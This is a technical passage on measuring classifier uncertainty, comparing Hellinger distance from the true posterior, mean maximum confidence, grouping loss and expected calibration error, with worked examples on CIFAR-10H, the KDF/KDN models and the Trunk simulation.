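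The joint distance also measures how easily someone who knew both distributions could tell them apart. By Gibbs and Su's product rule, in the scaling used here, 1 − H² multiplies over independent draws. With an average H² of 0.028, 1 − H² for 100 labelled inputs is 0.972 to the power of 100, or about 0.058. An ideal test on those inputs would have a false alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to at most about 0.058.

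The joint distance depends on m(x), the distribution of the test inputs. Suppose H² is 0.001 near the training data, while far away the true class probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the model gives one class probability 1, so H² is 0.293. The same model then has a joint distance of 0.063 if 1% of the test inputs are far away, and 0.383 if half of them are.

### Why single labels can't reveal the distance

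Outside simulations, researchers usually have only one label for each input, drawn from the true posterior. These labels are enough to estimate accuracy, but not Hellinger distance, no matter how many inputs there are.

Suppose a model that predicts q has loss L(q, k) when the label is k. Its expected loss, p_1·L(q, 1) + … + p_K·L(q, K), is linear in the true class probabilities p_k, and so is the difference between two models' expected losses. For log loss, this difference equals the difference between the models' KL divergences from the truth, so we can use labels to tell which model is closer and by how much.

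A loss that did the same for squared Hellinger distance would need the difference between two models' squared distances to be linear in p, and it isn't. For example, suppose one model outputs (0.9, 0.1) and another outputs (0.5, 0.5). The first model's squared distance is lower by 0.242 if the truth is (1, 0) and higher by 0.391 if the truth is (0, 1). If the difference were linear, the first model's squared distance would be higher by 0.075 when the truth is (0.5, 0.5), but it is higher by 0.106, so no loss on single labels can produce all three differences.

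A theorem by Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, shows how general the problem is. It concerns two families of divergences:

- An f-divergence has the form Σ q_k · f(p_k/q_k) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. Squared Hellinger distance, total variation and KL divergence all belong to this family.
- A Bregman divergence is the gap at p between a convex function and its tangent at q. The extra expected loss from predicting q instead of p has this form for any proper scoring rule, apart from technical conditions.

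Jiao and colleagues prove that, for two or more classes, only KL divergence and its multiples are both f-divergences and Bregman divergences. Squared Hellinger distance and total variation are f-divergences, and the extra loss of a proper scoring rule is a Bregman divergence, so neither distance is the extra loss of any proper scoring rule.

An f-divergence, such as the squared Hellinger distance, never increases when we merge classes, but a Bregman divergence can. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the prediction is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The sum of squared differences, which is the Bregman divergence for the Brier score, rises from 0.06 to 0.08 when we merge the first two classes, although merging only discards a distinction. The squared Hellinger distance stays at 0.020. Jiao and colleagues show that with three or more classes, KL divergence is essentially the only Bregman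 divergence that never increases under merging and similar processing. So with three or more classes, a measure that has this property and also lets us compare models using single labels can take infinite values.

It is tempting to get around the problem by treating each label as the truth, so that an input labelled "cat" has a true posterior of 1 for "cat". The squared distance is then 1 − √q_y, where y is the label, and its expected value is

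1 − (p_1·√q_1 + … + p_K·√q_K)

The values √q_k form a vector of length 1, and the sum is largest when this vector points in the same direction as p. The best prediction is therefore proportional to p_k², not p_k. If the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3), their squares are 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing by the sum of the squares gives (0.845, 0.155). This prediction has an expected score of 0.238, which is better than the 0.250 from predicting the true probabilities.

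The distortion can be much larger with more classes. If one of ten classes has a probability of 0.6 and the other nine share the rest equally, the best prediction for the first is 0.953. Selecting models by this score would reward overconfidence, which researchers usually want to detect.

No fixed number of labels per input gives an unbiased estimate of the Hellinger distance. The expected value of anything computed from n independent labels is a polynomial in the true probabilities, and the distance is not a polynomial because it depends on their square roots. The bias shrinks as n grows, so one way to approximate the true probabilities is to have many people label each input.

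### Many human labels per image

The best-known dataset of this kind is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They recruited 2,571 people online, each of whom sorted 200 images into the ten classes. They included an obvious image every 20 trials to check attention, and excluded 14 people who did badly on these. This left 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 for each image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are so small that people disagree about some of them.

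Even 51 votes give a noisy estimate of the true class probabilities. Suppose those probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) and a model predicts them exactly. The average squared distance between its prediction and the vote shares is about 0.0025 with 51 votes and 0.043 with five, which correspond to distances of 0.05 and 0.21. The problem is worse for small probabilities. If 2% of people would choose a second class, there is a 36% chance that none of 51 voters does. The vote shares are then (1, 0), and a perfect model's prediction is 0.10 away from them.

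*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares ways of training on such votes. It varies the number of votes by redrawing 5, 10, 25 or 50 per image from the recorded shares. This shows the effect of having fewer votes, but not the error in the recorded shares, because the votes are redrawn as if those shares were the true probabilities.

A more basic concern is Peterson and colleagues' assumption that vote shares approximate the probability of each class given the image. People click on the class they find most likely. If everyone looked at a blurred photograph and correctly judged it 55% likely to be a cat and 45% likely to be a dog, all of them would click "cat". The votes would be unanimous, at a Hellinger distance of 0.51 from the true probabilities. Careless clicks have the opposite effect and spread the votes too widely across classes.

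Still, the votes contain useful information. When Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on vote shares instead of single labels, average accuracy on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and average log loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On a set of less similar photographs, such as zebras in place of horses, log loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8. These results support using votes for training, but they are weaker support for treating votes as the exact truth, because a rough approximation could bring the same gains.

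Researchers who test models against CIFAR-10H must also decide whether to train the models on it first. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trains its models only on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and saves the CIFAR-10H votes for testing, to find out whether models develop human-like uncertainty without training on them. A model trained on the votes could score well by learning the voters' habits, including their mistakes.

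Many comparisons with human votes don't measure a distance between distributions. *Same Target, Different Basins* reports, among other measures, the rank correlation between the entropy of the model's output and that of the votes. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) likewise examines whether a model's uncertainty corresponds to the amount of human disagreement. Entropy is the same for (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so a model can score well on such measures while giving the wrong class the higher probability. The Hellinger distance between those two distributions is 0.289.

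*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates annotators for tasks without repeated labels. One of its datasets consists of photographs of skin conditions, and the public release has no separate diagnoses by different doctors for each image. The paper therefore generates artificial annotators whose confusions and level of agreement match published figures for dermatologists. The distance between a model's predictions and these annotators' answers partly measures disagreement with the simulation. Another dataset contains heavily shrunken skin images. The true posterior depends on the image the model receives, and doctors who saw a sharper version would be more certain than the shrunken one justifies.

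None of this extends easily to unknown classes, because people shown a house number could only choose a class it doesn't belong to.

### A reference posterior

Another substitute is to compare a method that needs little compute with one that needs a great deal. Izmailov and colleagues (2021) do this for Bayesian neural networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* Statisticians also use "posterior" for the distribution over such a network's weights. Kristiadi and colleagues approximated this distribution with a Gaussian, while Izmailov and colleagues sampled from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

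This method treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape in which more plausible weights lie lower. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for numerical errors. After enough repetitions, sets of weights appear in proportion to their plausibility, and the average of their predictions serves as the reference.

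This takes a great deal of computation, particularly because Izmailov and colleagues used the whole training set at every step instead of small batches. They still did it for networks as large as a 20-layer ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They then measured how far methods that need less computation were from the reference, using total variation instead of Hellinger distance.

According to *Looking at the posterior* (2022), these computations show that simple approximations can describe the distribution over weights badly. But ensembles, which average a few separately trained networks, often approximate it better than more advanced methods do. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still calls the result of these computations a gold standard, and also reports that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from it.

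The reference is a gold standard for approximating one particular Bayesian model, which is a narrower aim than matching the true class probabilities. It depends on the network's architecture and on which weights the researchers considered plausible before seeing any data. Suppose the truth is (0.6, 0.4), the reference gives (0.8, 0.2) and a faster method gives (0.7, 0.3). The faster method has a total variation distance of 0.1 from both the reference and the truth, while the reference is 0.2 from the truth. Scoring against the reference therefore penalizes the faster method for a difference that brings it closer to the truth. This could easily happen far from the training data, where the labels do little to correct a poor choice of model.

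### Calibrated models far from the truth

Ordinary labels are enough to check calibration, but a calibrated model is not always close to the true posterior. In the earlier example, the calibrated model's confidence is always 0.8, while the true probability of the predicted class is 1.0 for half the inputs and 0.6 for the rest. The model always predicts the more probable class, yet the average H² is 0.065, which corresponds to a distance of 0.255.

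Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this kind of error, known as grouping loss. It arises when inputs with the same predicted probabilities have different true ones. They use a decomposition of the expected loss under a proper scoring rule into three parts:

- Calibration loss is the divergence between the prediction and the average true posterior of all the inputs that get this prediction.
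- Grouping loss is the divergence between that average and the true posterior of each input.
- Irreducible loss is what remains even for perfect predictions, because the labels are random.

*Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes grouping loss as an information gap, because the model's score has lost information that the input contained. Correcting the score afterwards can't restore that information, because inputs with the same score still get the same probability.

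Squared Hellinger distance doesn't split in this way, so it can favor an overconfident model even when the true probabilities are known. Among models that can't separate the two halves of the example, the one with the lowest average H² gives every input a confidence of 0.887, not the calibrated 0.8. Its average H² is 0.058, compared with 0.065 for the calibrated model. In general, the shared prediction with the lowest average H² for a group gives each class k a probability proportional to the square of the group's average √p_k. Treating labels as the truth is the extreme case, in which every p_k is 0 or 1. A low Hellinger distance from the truth therefore doesn't prove good calibration unless it is close to zero.

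Perez-Lebel and colleagues can't measure grouping loss exactly because it depends on the true posterior, but they estimate a lower bound from labels. They use a decision tree to divide inputs with similar confidence, such as 0.7, into regions. If the predicted class is correct 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another of equal size, the average squared deviation of the true probabilities from 0.7 is at least 0.01. This bound leaves out variation within each region, so the real grouping loss may be larger.

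Two biases would inflate this estimate. Grouping similar scores mixes inputs that the model did distinguish, and accuracy in small regions varies by chance. Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for both, and use separate data to draw the regions and to measure accuracy in them. In a simulation with a known posterior, the corrected bound was close to the true grouping loss when the regions were fine enough, whereas the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

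Perez-Lebel and colleagues then tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one part of the input space and underconfident in another. Results on corrupted photographs were similar. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss.

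They found the same pattern in a language model they trained to recognize five topics, with grouping loss on questions about five new topics but no evidence of it on the familiar ones. So calibration seems to be a worse guide to the true posterior on shifted data, even after recalibration. The low values on familiar data are less conclusive, because a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out a large loss.

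To reduce grouping loss, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) uses the same kind of regions to correct predictions. It replaces each score with the average label among inputs with the same score and region. In the example above, this gives 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 0.7 for every input. Each region needs enough labels to estimate this average. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) describes the same trade-off for decision trees. Small leaves tend to lower grouping loss by separating inputs with different true probabilities, but calibration loss tends to rise because each leaf has fewer training examples from which to estimate its probability.

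The lower bound on the average squared error also gives a lower bound on Hellinger distance. For two classes, the inequalities above imply that H² is at least half the squared error in the probability. In the example with regions of 60% and 80%, the average squared error is at least 0.01, so the average H² is at least 0.005 and the distance at least 0.071. With more classes, we can merge all the classes except the predicted one and do the same calculation, because merging can't increase the distance. We can therefore use labels to show that a model is far from the true posterior, but not that it is close.

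## Both measures applied to the same classifiers

Dey and colleagues use both Hellinger distance and MMC to compare an ordinary random forest and ReLU network with their kernel density versions, KDF and KDN, on simulated data.

### From a forest or network to a kernel density model

KDF and KDN use the regions into which a trained parent model divides the input space. In a forest, two inputs belong to the same region if they end up in the same leaf of every tree. In a ReLU network, they belong to the same region if they activate the same units. The outermost regions extend to infinity. A forest gives the same probabilities to every input in a region, so if its confidence is high at the edge of the data, it stays high at any distance.

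Dey and colleagues keep only the regions that contain training points and fit one Gaussian to each, ignoring correlations between dimensions. Each Gaussian's centre is the average of the points in its region. Its variance along each dimension is the variance of those points plus a tiny constant, which prevents a width of zero when a region contains a single point.

For a new input, the model uses only the Gaussian of the nearest region, where nearness depends on how similarly the parent model treats two inputs. For a forest, the similarity is the share of trees in which both inputs reach the same leaf. For a network, Dey and colleagues define an activation path as one unit from each layer. The similarity is the share of all possible paths on which each unit is in the same state, on or off, for both inputs.

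A network with four hidden layers of 1,000 units has a trillion such paths, but the similarity can be computed without listing them. A path matches only if its unit in every layer matches, so the similarity is the product of the shares of matching units in each layer. If 90% of the units match in each layer, the similarity is 0.656 (0.9⁴) with four layers and 0.349 with ten. This drop could be a problem for deep networks, so Dey and colleagues tested the effect of depth on simulated points and pictures of clothing. Similarity fell with depth in networks with random weights, but after training it stayed relatively high for pairs from the same class.

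The distance between two inputs is 1 minus their similarity. It is zero for any two inputs in the same region, so it doesn't measure how far an input is from the region's centre. The Gaussian measures that using Euclidean distance.

The model then estimates the density of each class y at the input x:

f_y(x) = (n_ry / n_y) · G(x) + b / log(n)

Here G is the Gaussian of the nearest region r, n_ry is the number of training points of class y in that region, n_y is the number of class y points in the whole training set, and n is the total number of training points. The last term is the small constant that is the same for every class.

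Many regions contain only a few points, so n_ry gives a poor estimate of the class shares. Dey and colleagues therefore also count points from other regions, weighting each by its similarity raised to the power γ·log(n). They choose γ using held-out data. With γ = 1 and 10,000 training points, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.38, and 0.5 gives 0.002. Calculating the weights requires comparing every pair of training points, so the computation grows with the square of their number.

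### What the constant does

Bayes' rule turns the densities into a posterior. If we leave out the weighting of other regions and write c for the constant b/log(n), the result simplifies to a mixture:

predicted posterior = w · (class shares in the nearest region) + (1 − w) · (class shares in the training data)

w = s·G(x) / (s·G(x) + c)

where s is the share of all training points that lie in the region. The model of Meinke and Hein has much the same form, but mixes in the uniform distribution instead of the class shares.

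Suppose two balanced classes lie in two dimensions, and a region holds 10 of the 10,000 training points, nine of them from the first class. The region's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each dimension, and c is 0.0001. At the centre, w is 0.998, so confidence is 0.90, almost exactly the first class's share of the region's points. Confidence falls to 0.85 at three standard deviations from the centre, 0.57 at four, and 0.50 to several decimal places at six.

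Far from the training data, w tends to zero, so the class probabilities converge to the prior, as Dey and colleagues prove. Their proof requires only that the widths of the Gaussians are bounded and not zero. The theorem doesn't give the distance needed to bring the probabilities within a chosen tolerance of the prior, but the mixture formula does, because no class probability can differ from the prior by more than w. In the example, w falls below 0.01 at a distance of 0.235, or 4.7 standard deviations.

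Both that distance and the fit near the data depend on c. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the paper, adds up the Gaussians of all the regions and sets c from the data. It divides the lowest density that the model gives to any training point by a multiple of the number of points, which keeps c small relative to the density wherever there are data.

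In a later version, Dey and colleagues list b as exp(−10⁻⁷), which is practically 1. With 10,000 training points, c would then be 0.109, and confidence at the centre of the region in the example would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. A constant that large would pull many predictions towards the prior in the middle of the data, so the value may be a misprint.

### Six simulated problems

Dey and colleagues simulate six problems with two equally common classes:

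- **Gaussian XOR:** each class forms two round clusters in opposite corners of a square. (The printed definition gives both classes the same centres, which must be a slip, since nothing would then distinguish them.)
- **Spiral:** the classes follow the interleaved arms of a spiral.
- **Circle:** one class lies around a circle of radius 0.75 and the other around a circle of radius 1.
- **Sinewave:** the classes follow the curves sin(πx) and cos(πx).
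- **Polynomial:** the classes follow the curves x and x³.
- **Trunk:** the classes are two overlapping Gaussian clouds, in any number of dimensions.

Dey and colleagues train each model on 10,000 points, half from each class. They calculate Hellinger distance on in-distribution points and MMC on 1,000 points at increasing distances from the data. KDF and KDN improve on the models they were derived from by both measures, with nearly the same accuracy. The results are presented as curves, which show the direction of the improvement more clearly than its size.

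The early version, which includes all the problems except Trunk, measures confidence in a square ring that reaches five times as far out as the data. The ordinary forest and network had an MMC close to 1 there, while KDF and KDN stayed around 0.5.

One of the paper's results shows why it helps to have both measures on the same points. With small training sets, KDF and KDN were less confident than their parents on in-distribution points, catching up only as the training sets grew. MMC alone doesn't show whether the lower confidence was an improvement or a loss of information. But their Hellinger distance was also lower, so their estimates were closer to the truth overall, and the parents' extra confidence was probably unjustified.

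The ordinary network was usually more confident in the empty ring than among the data. Its AUROC was between 0.02 and 0.33 on the five problems, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for KDF and KDN. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution points, KDF and KDN still accepted between 28% and 41% of the ring's points on average. This is probably because some in-distribution points lie where the classes overlap and rightly get a confidence near 0.5, as the ring's points do.

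These simulations use Hellinger distance only as an in-distribution measure. When Dey and colleagues note in a figure caption that values near 0.5 are good, they mean MMC far from the data. A Hellinger distance of 0.5 would be very bad, since it is the distance between a uniform output and a true posterior of about (0.996, 0.004).

For most of the problems, Hellinger distance is undefined far from the data, because the data stop at the edge of a square. This is partly because of how Dey and colleagues generate the data. If they let the Gaussian clusters of the XOR problem continue past the edge, the true log-odds at (3, 3) would be about 47, so the class there would be almost certain.

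### What people answered far from the data

The early version also supports 0.5 with human judgments. Dey and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded 24 who failed attention checks or skipped too many questions. Each person saw 100 plots of the spiral or XOR data, with 100 points per plot, and estimated the class probability of a new point that could lie well outside the data. Along one line through the spiral, the average answer approached 0.5 as the point moved away from the data, while the ordinary forest and network became more confident.

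This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dey and colleagues averaged people's answers before looking at confidence. The average would also be 0.5 if half the people were sure of one class and half were sure of the other. The MMC of the individual answers would be more informative. Even if each person answered 0.5, that would only show what people consider sensible for a spiral that stops, not the true posterior for data whose pattern continues.

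### The Trunk simulation on a distant circle

The pattern does continue in the Trunk simulation. The two classes are Gaussians with variance 1 in every dimension, centred at μ and −μ, and the i-th component of μ is √(1/i). The centres are 2 apart in the first dimension, 1.41 apart in the second and 1.15 apart in the third. The documentation for treeple's *make trunk mixture classification*, a function that generates such data, describes the signal as weakening relative to the noise as dimensions are added.

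The problem is named after G. V. Trunk, who used it to show a difficulty with high-dimensional data. Each new dimension carries some information about the class, but a classifier must estimate the centres from a finite sample, and the estimation errors add up. According to PRTools' *gentrunk*, another generator, a classifier that picks the nearest estimated centre always shows "peaking" for a finite training set, meaning its performance gets worse again beyond some number of dimensions.

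A Gaussian's density is never exactly zero, so the Trunk simulation has a true posterior everywhere. The log-odds in favour of the first class are 2μ·x, by the same calculation as for Gaussians in one dimension. In two dimensions μ is (1, 0.707) and has length 1.225. On a circle of radius 20 around the origin, the log-odds are therefore

2 · 20 · 1.225 · cos θ ≈ 49 · cos θ

where θ is the angle between x and μ. The true posterior is (0.5, 0.5) only where the circle crosses the boundary between the classes, at 90 degrees. At 80 degrees the first class already has a probability of 0.9998. Averaging confidence around the whole circle gives

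MMC ≈ 1 − 2·log(2) / (49π) ≈ 0.991

A model that outputs the true class probabilities has an MMC of 0.991 on this circle, far above the target of 0.5. A model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) everywhere there meets the target exactly, but its Hellinger distance from the true probabilities is about 0.54 at nearly every point and above 0.5 on 93% of the circle.

The result depends on the scale of the data. In their test on circles, Dey and colleagues divide the training data by the distance from the origin to the farthest training point, but they don't say whether they did this for Trunk. The farthest of 10,000 Trunk points in two dimensions is typically about 5.2 from the origin. If they rescaled the data, a radius of 20 corresponds to about 104 in the original units, and the true MMC rises to 0.998, slightly farther from the target of 0.5.

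Without rescaling, the position of a fixed radius relative to the data changes with the number of dimensions. The average squared distance of a Trunk point from the origin is the number of dimensions plus the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one term per dimension. The typical distance is about 2 in two dimensions, 20 at around 400 dimensions and 32 at 1,000. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the data lie between 29 and 35 from the origin, so a sphere of radius 20 lies in an empty region between the origin and the data.

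The true MMC on that sphere is about 0.85, lower than on the circle in two dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to μ, so a random point contains little of the signal that separates the classes. The curves would show confidence beyond the data only if Dey and colleagues chose the radius separately for each number of dimensions or rescaled the data.

### Three classifiers for the same problem

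The table compares three hypothetical classifiers on the two-dimensional Trunk problem, without rescaling. "Far" means the circle of radius 20. The classifier in the last row outputs the true posterior up to a distance of 10 from the origin and the prior beyond it. Each Hellinger distance is the square root of the average squared distance, so the far value for a constant output of (0.5, 0.5) is slightly below 0.54, which is the distance at most individual points.

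| Classifier | In-distribution Hellinger distance | Far MMC | Far Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the prior | 0.383 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| True posterior everywhere | 0 | 0.991 | 0 |
| True posterior near the data, prior beyond | 0 | 0.500 | 0.529 |

Far MMC, with a target of 0.5, rewards classifiers that return to the prior. A classifier that always outputs the prior scores perfectly, even though it is right only half the time and the best possible accuracy on this problem is 89%. With balanced classes, the target also matches the uniform output that Meinke and Hein want.

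In-distribution Hellinger distance is lowest for a classifier that outputs the true posterior where the data are. It separates the classifier that always outputs the prior from the other two, but it is zero for both of those because practically no data lie beyond 10. It would hardly change even if the last classifier switched to the prior much closer to the origin. If that classifier output the prior for every point more than 4 from the origin, which is about 0.5% of the data, its distance would still be below 0.04, although the correct class of most of these points is nearly certain.

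The last classifier therefore scores best on Dey and colleagues' combination of in-distribution Hellinger distance and far MMC, and it is the kind of classifier they designed KDF and KDN to be. The two measures are well suited to checking whether the design works, but not whether the prior is the right target.

A model would score well on Hellinger distance far from the data if it continued the true posterior outward, so on the Trunk problem this measure could reverse the ranking of KDN and its parent. Suppose the ordinary network is completely certain far from the data, as the theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts, and switches classes along a straight line through the origin. If that line is 10 degrees away from the true boundary, the network's distance on the circle is about 0.22, less than half the distance for a model that has returned to the prior. The model that returned to the prior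 would do better only if the line were off by more than 52 degrees.

Overconfidence of this kind is a much smaller error on Trunk than on a problem whose true posterior returns to 0.5, but an MMC near 1 would look equally bad on both. If the second classifier in the table swapped the two classes on the circle, its far MMC would still be 0.991, but its far Hellinger distance would be 0.979.

Far Hellinger distance is not necessarily the better measure, even where a simulation allows it. The true posterior at a radius of 20 describes inputs that the simulation would almost never produce. The chance that a Trunk point in two dimensions lands beyond that radius is less than one in 10⁷⁷. If a classifier trained on such data received an input from there, the input would almost certainly have come from another source, and the best answer would depend on that source.

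For instance, a recording error might multiply some inputs by ten. An input recorded at a distance of 20 in the direction of μ would then have a true distance of 2, where the first class has a probability of 0.993. Returning to the prior would discard this information, while the simulation's true posterior would be only slightly overconfident. If a broken sensor instead produced random values unrelated to the class, the prior would be right and the simulation's posterior would be badly wrong. To decide between the prior and the posterior, Dey and colleagues would have to specify how the far-away inputs arise and draw a class for each one, instead of placing points on a circle.

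## Expected calibration error and proper scoring rules

Computing Hellinger distance requires the true posterior, which researchers seldom know. Under covariate shift, they can still collect labels, which are enough to evaluate a model's predictions with expected calibration error (ECE) or proper scoring rules. ECE compares confidence with accuracy. Proper scoring rules, such as log loss and the Brier score, compare each predicted posterior with the label.

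To compute ECE, Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and sort the test inputs into them by confidence. For each bin m they calculate the accuracy, acc_m, and the average confidence, conf_m. They then average the gaps between the two, counting each bin in proportion to its share of the inputs, w_m:

ECE = w_1·|acc_1 − conf_1| + … + w_M·|acc_M − conf_M|

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half of its inputs and classifies 70% of them correctly. It assigns 0.6 to the other half and classifies 80% of those correctly. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each half, so ECE is 0.2. But MMC and overall accuracy are both 0.75, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

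### How ECE limits the gap between MMC and accuracy

Comparing MMC with accuracy can hide miscalibration, as in this example, but it can't exaggerate it. MMC is the sum of w_m·conf_m over all the bins, and accuracy is the sum of w_m·acc_m, so

MMC − accuracy = w_1·(conf_1 − acc_1) + … + w_M·(conf_M − acc_M)

ECE is the same sum with each gap replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values, and therefore

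|MMC − accuracy| ≤ ECE

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes ECE in nearly this form, using the average of correctness minus confidence in each bin. The proof doesn't depend on where the bins lie. The two sides of the inequality are equal if a single bin covers the whole range or if the model is overconfident in every bin. Splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it.

The difference between them follows the same pattern as for OCE and the largest class prior:

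ECE = (MMC − accuracy) + 2u

Here u is the average amount by which accuracy exceeds confidence, counting bins where it doesn't as zero. In the example u is 0.1, which gives an ECE of 0.2. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates overconfidence and underconfidence separately, so users can see which way a model errs.

### ECE on unknown classes

If every answer on unknown classes counts as wrong, accuracy is zero, so ECE equals MMC and can't fall below 1/K. The KDN classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had an MMC of 0.11 on house numbers, so its ECE there would also be 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.10.

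Mixing familiar and unknown inputs in one test set makes ECE harder to interpret. Suppose half the inputs are familiar, half come from unknown classes, and two models with ten classes both get every familiar input right. One model gives every input a confidence of 0.5. It is right half the time, so its ECE is 0, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. The other model gives the familiar inputs a confidence of 1 and the unknown ones 0.1. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, although it would be far more useful.

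A very high ECE indicates inaccurate probabilities, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, but an uninformative model can have a low ECE. A classifier that always outputs the class prior has an ECE of zero in-distribution, and its ECE stays at zero under covariate shift only if the class proportions stay the same. If the largest class makes up 70% of the training data and 50% of the new data, the classifier's ECE rises from 0 to 0.2.

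### Bins and small test sets

Errors can cancel within a bin just as they can across the whole test set, a problem that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also notes. Suppose half the inputs in a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.72, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.98. Every confidence is off by 0.1, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE.

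Narrower bins would reveal these errors, but they contain fewer inputs, so chance has a larger effect. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 inputs confidences close to 0.8. If we sort them by confidence into ten bins of 100, the accuracy in a bin will differ from its confidence by about 0.03 on average, just by chance. ECE counts every such difference as an error, so it is about 0.03 instead of 0. With 100 bins of ten inputs, it is about 0.10.

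This bias mainly affects well-calibrated models. If the true gap is 0.2 in every bin of 100 predictions, chance makes the observed gap larger about as often as smaller, and the average stays near 0.2. In simulations with models whose true calibration error was known, *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) found that estimated ECE depended more on test set size when the model was better calibrated. An improvement in ECE from 0.03 to 0.02 may therefore mean little unless both test sets are the same size.

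*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the ECESweep rule to choose the number of bins for language models. The rule keeps adding bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. It assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, which is reasonable for familiar inputs but could easily fail on shifted ones.

No estimator can measure calibration error accurately in every case. A two-class model might give the first class probabilities that are all close to 0.5 and all different. If each input has an even chance of belonging to that class, the model is calibrated. But the exact probability might instead determine the class, in a pattern too irregular to guess. The gap between the predicted and true probabilities is then about 0.5 everywhere, and the average squared gap is 0.25. With one label for each probability,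 a sample looks the same in both cases, so any estimate of the average squared gap is off by at least 0.125 in one of them, however large the sample is. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a general version of this result. The second case is implausible for a real classifier, and estimators rule it out by assuming that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

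### Removing the bias

With that assumption, most of the bias can be removed. An input's residual is 1 minus the confidence if the model is right, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. Squaring a bin's average residual almost always gives a positive number, even for a calibrated model, because chance deviations rarely cancel exactly. In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the residuals of two different inputs in the same bin and average over all such pairs. If the model is calibrated, the two residuals are independent and each averages zero, so their product also averages zero, even in a small bin. If confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7, the product averages (−0.2)², or 0.04. This average estimates the squared error, so its square root is comparable with the usual ECE.

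Sun and colleagues also derive a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true error in, say, 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula doesn't work because the random error in the estimate shrinks faster with sample size for a calibrated model than for a miscalibrated one. Their interval adjusts for this and never includes negative values. If it includes zero, the test data can't distinguish the model from a calibrated one, though that may only mean there are too few data. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test data, contain the true error less often than they should, especially when the error is small.

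Chatterjee and Barber estimate the squared calibration error without bins. They sort the inputs by predicted probability, multiply the residuals of each pair of neighbours and average the products. On average, the estimate is never above the true value and falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of inputs and V is the total amount by which the gap between outcomes and predictions rises and falls as the predicted probability increases. With V = 1 and 1,000 inputs, this limit is 0.002. The estimate also has random error, for which the guarantee is weak. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is guaranteed only to lie within 0.031 of its average with 95% probability. For comparison, a constant gap of 0.2 gives a squared error of 0.04. The random error in practice is probably much smaller, since the guarantee holds for every possible model.

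Kernel estimates are another alternative to bins. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.8, they average over all the inputs but give more weight to those with a confidence near 0.8. Choosing how quickly the weights fall off is similar to choosing a bin width. Berta and colleagues distinguish these estimates from the "kernel calibration error", which uses similar mathematics but is a separate measure with its own scale.

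### Calibrating all the class probabilities

Ordinary ECE uses only the largest predicted probability. If the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and a model always outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), its ECE is 0, even though its probabilities for the other two classes are each off by 0.3. Class-wise ECE, which *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) describes, computes the calibration error for each class against the rest and averages the results. In this example the three errors are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, so the class-wise ECE is 0.2.

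The strictest standard applies to the whole vector. Among all the inputs for which the model outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the classes should occur in those proportions. Binning is of little use here because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of classes. For ten classes, the scheme that Sun and colleagues use gives 512 bins at two divisions per dimension and nearly two million at five. Their estimator can also be restricted to the largest few probabilities. The conditions for a valid interval can all hold only when there are at most three free probabilities, so the guarantee can cover the top three classes out of ten but not all ten.

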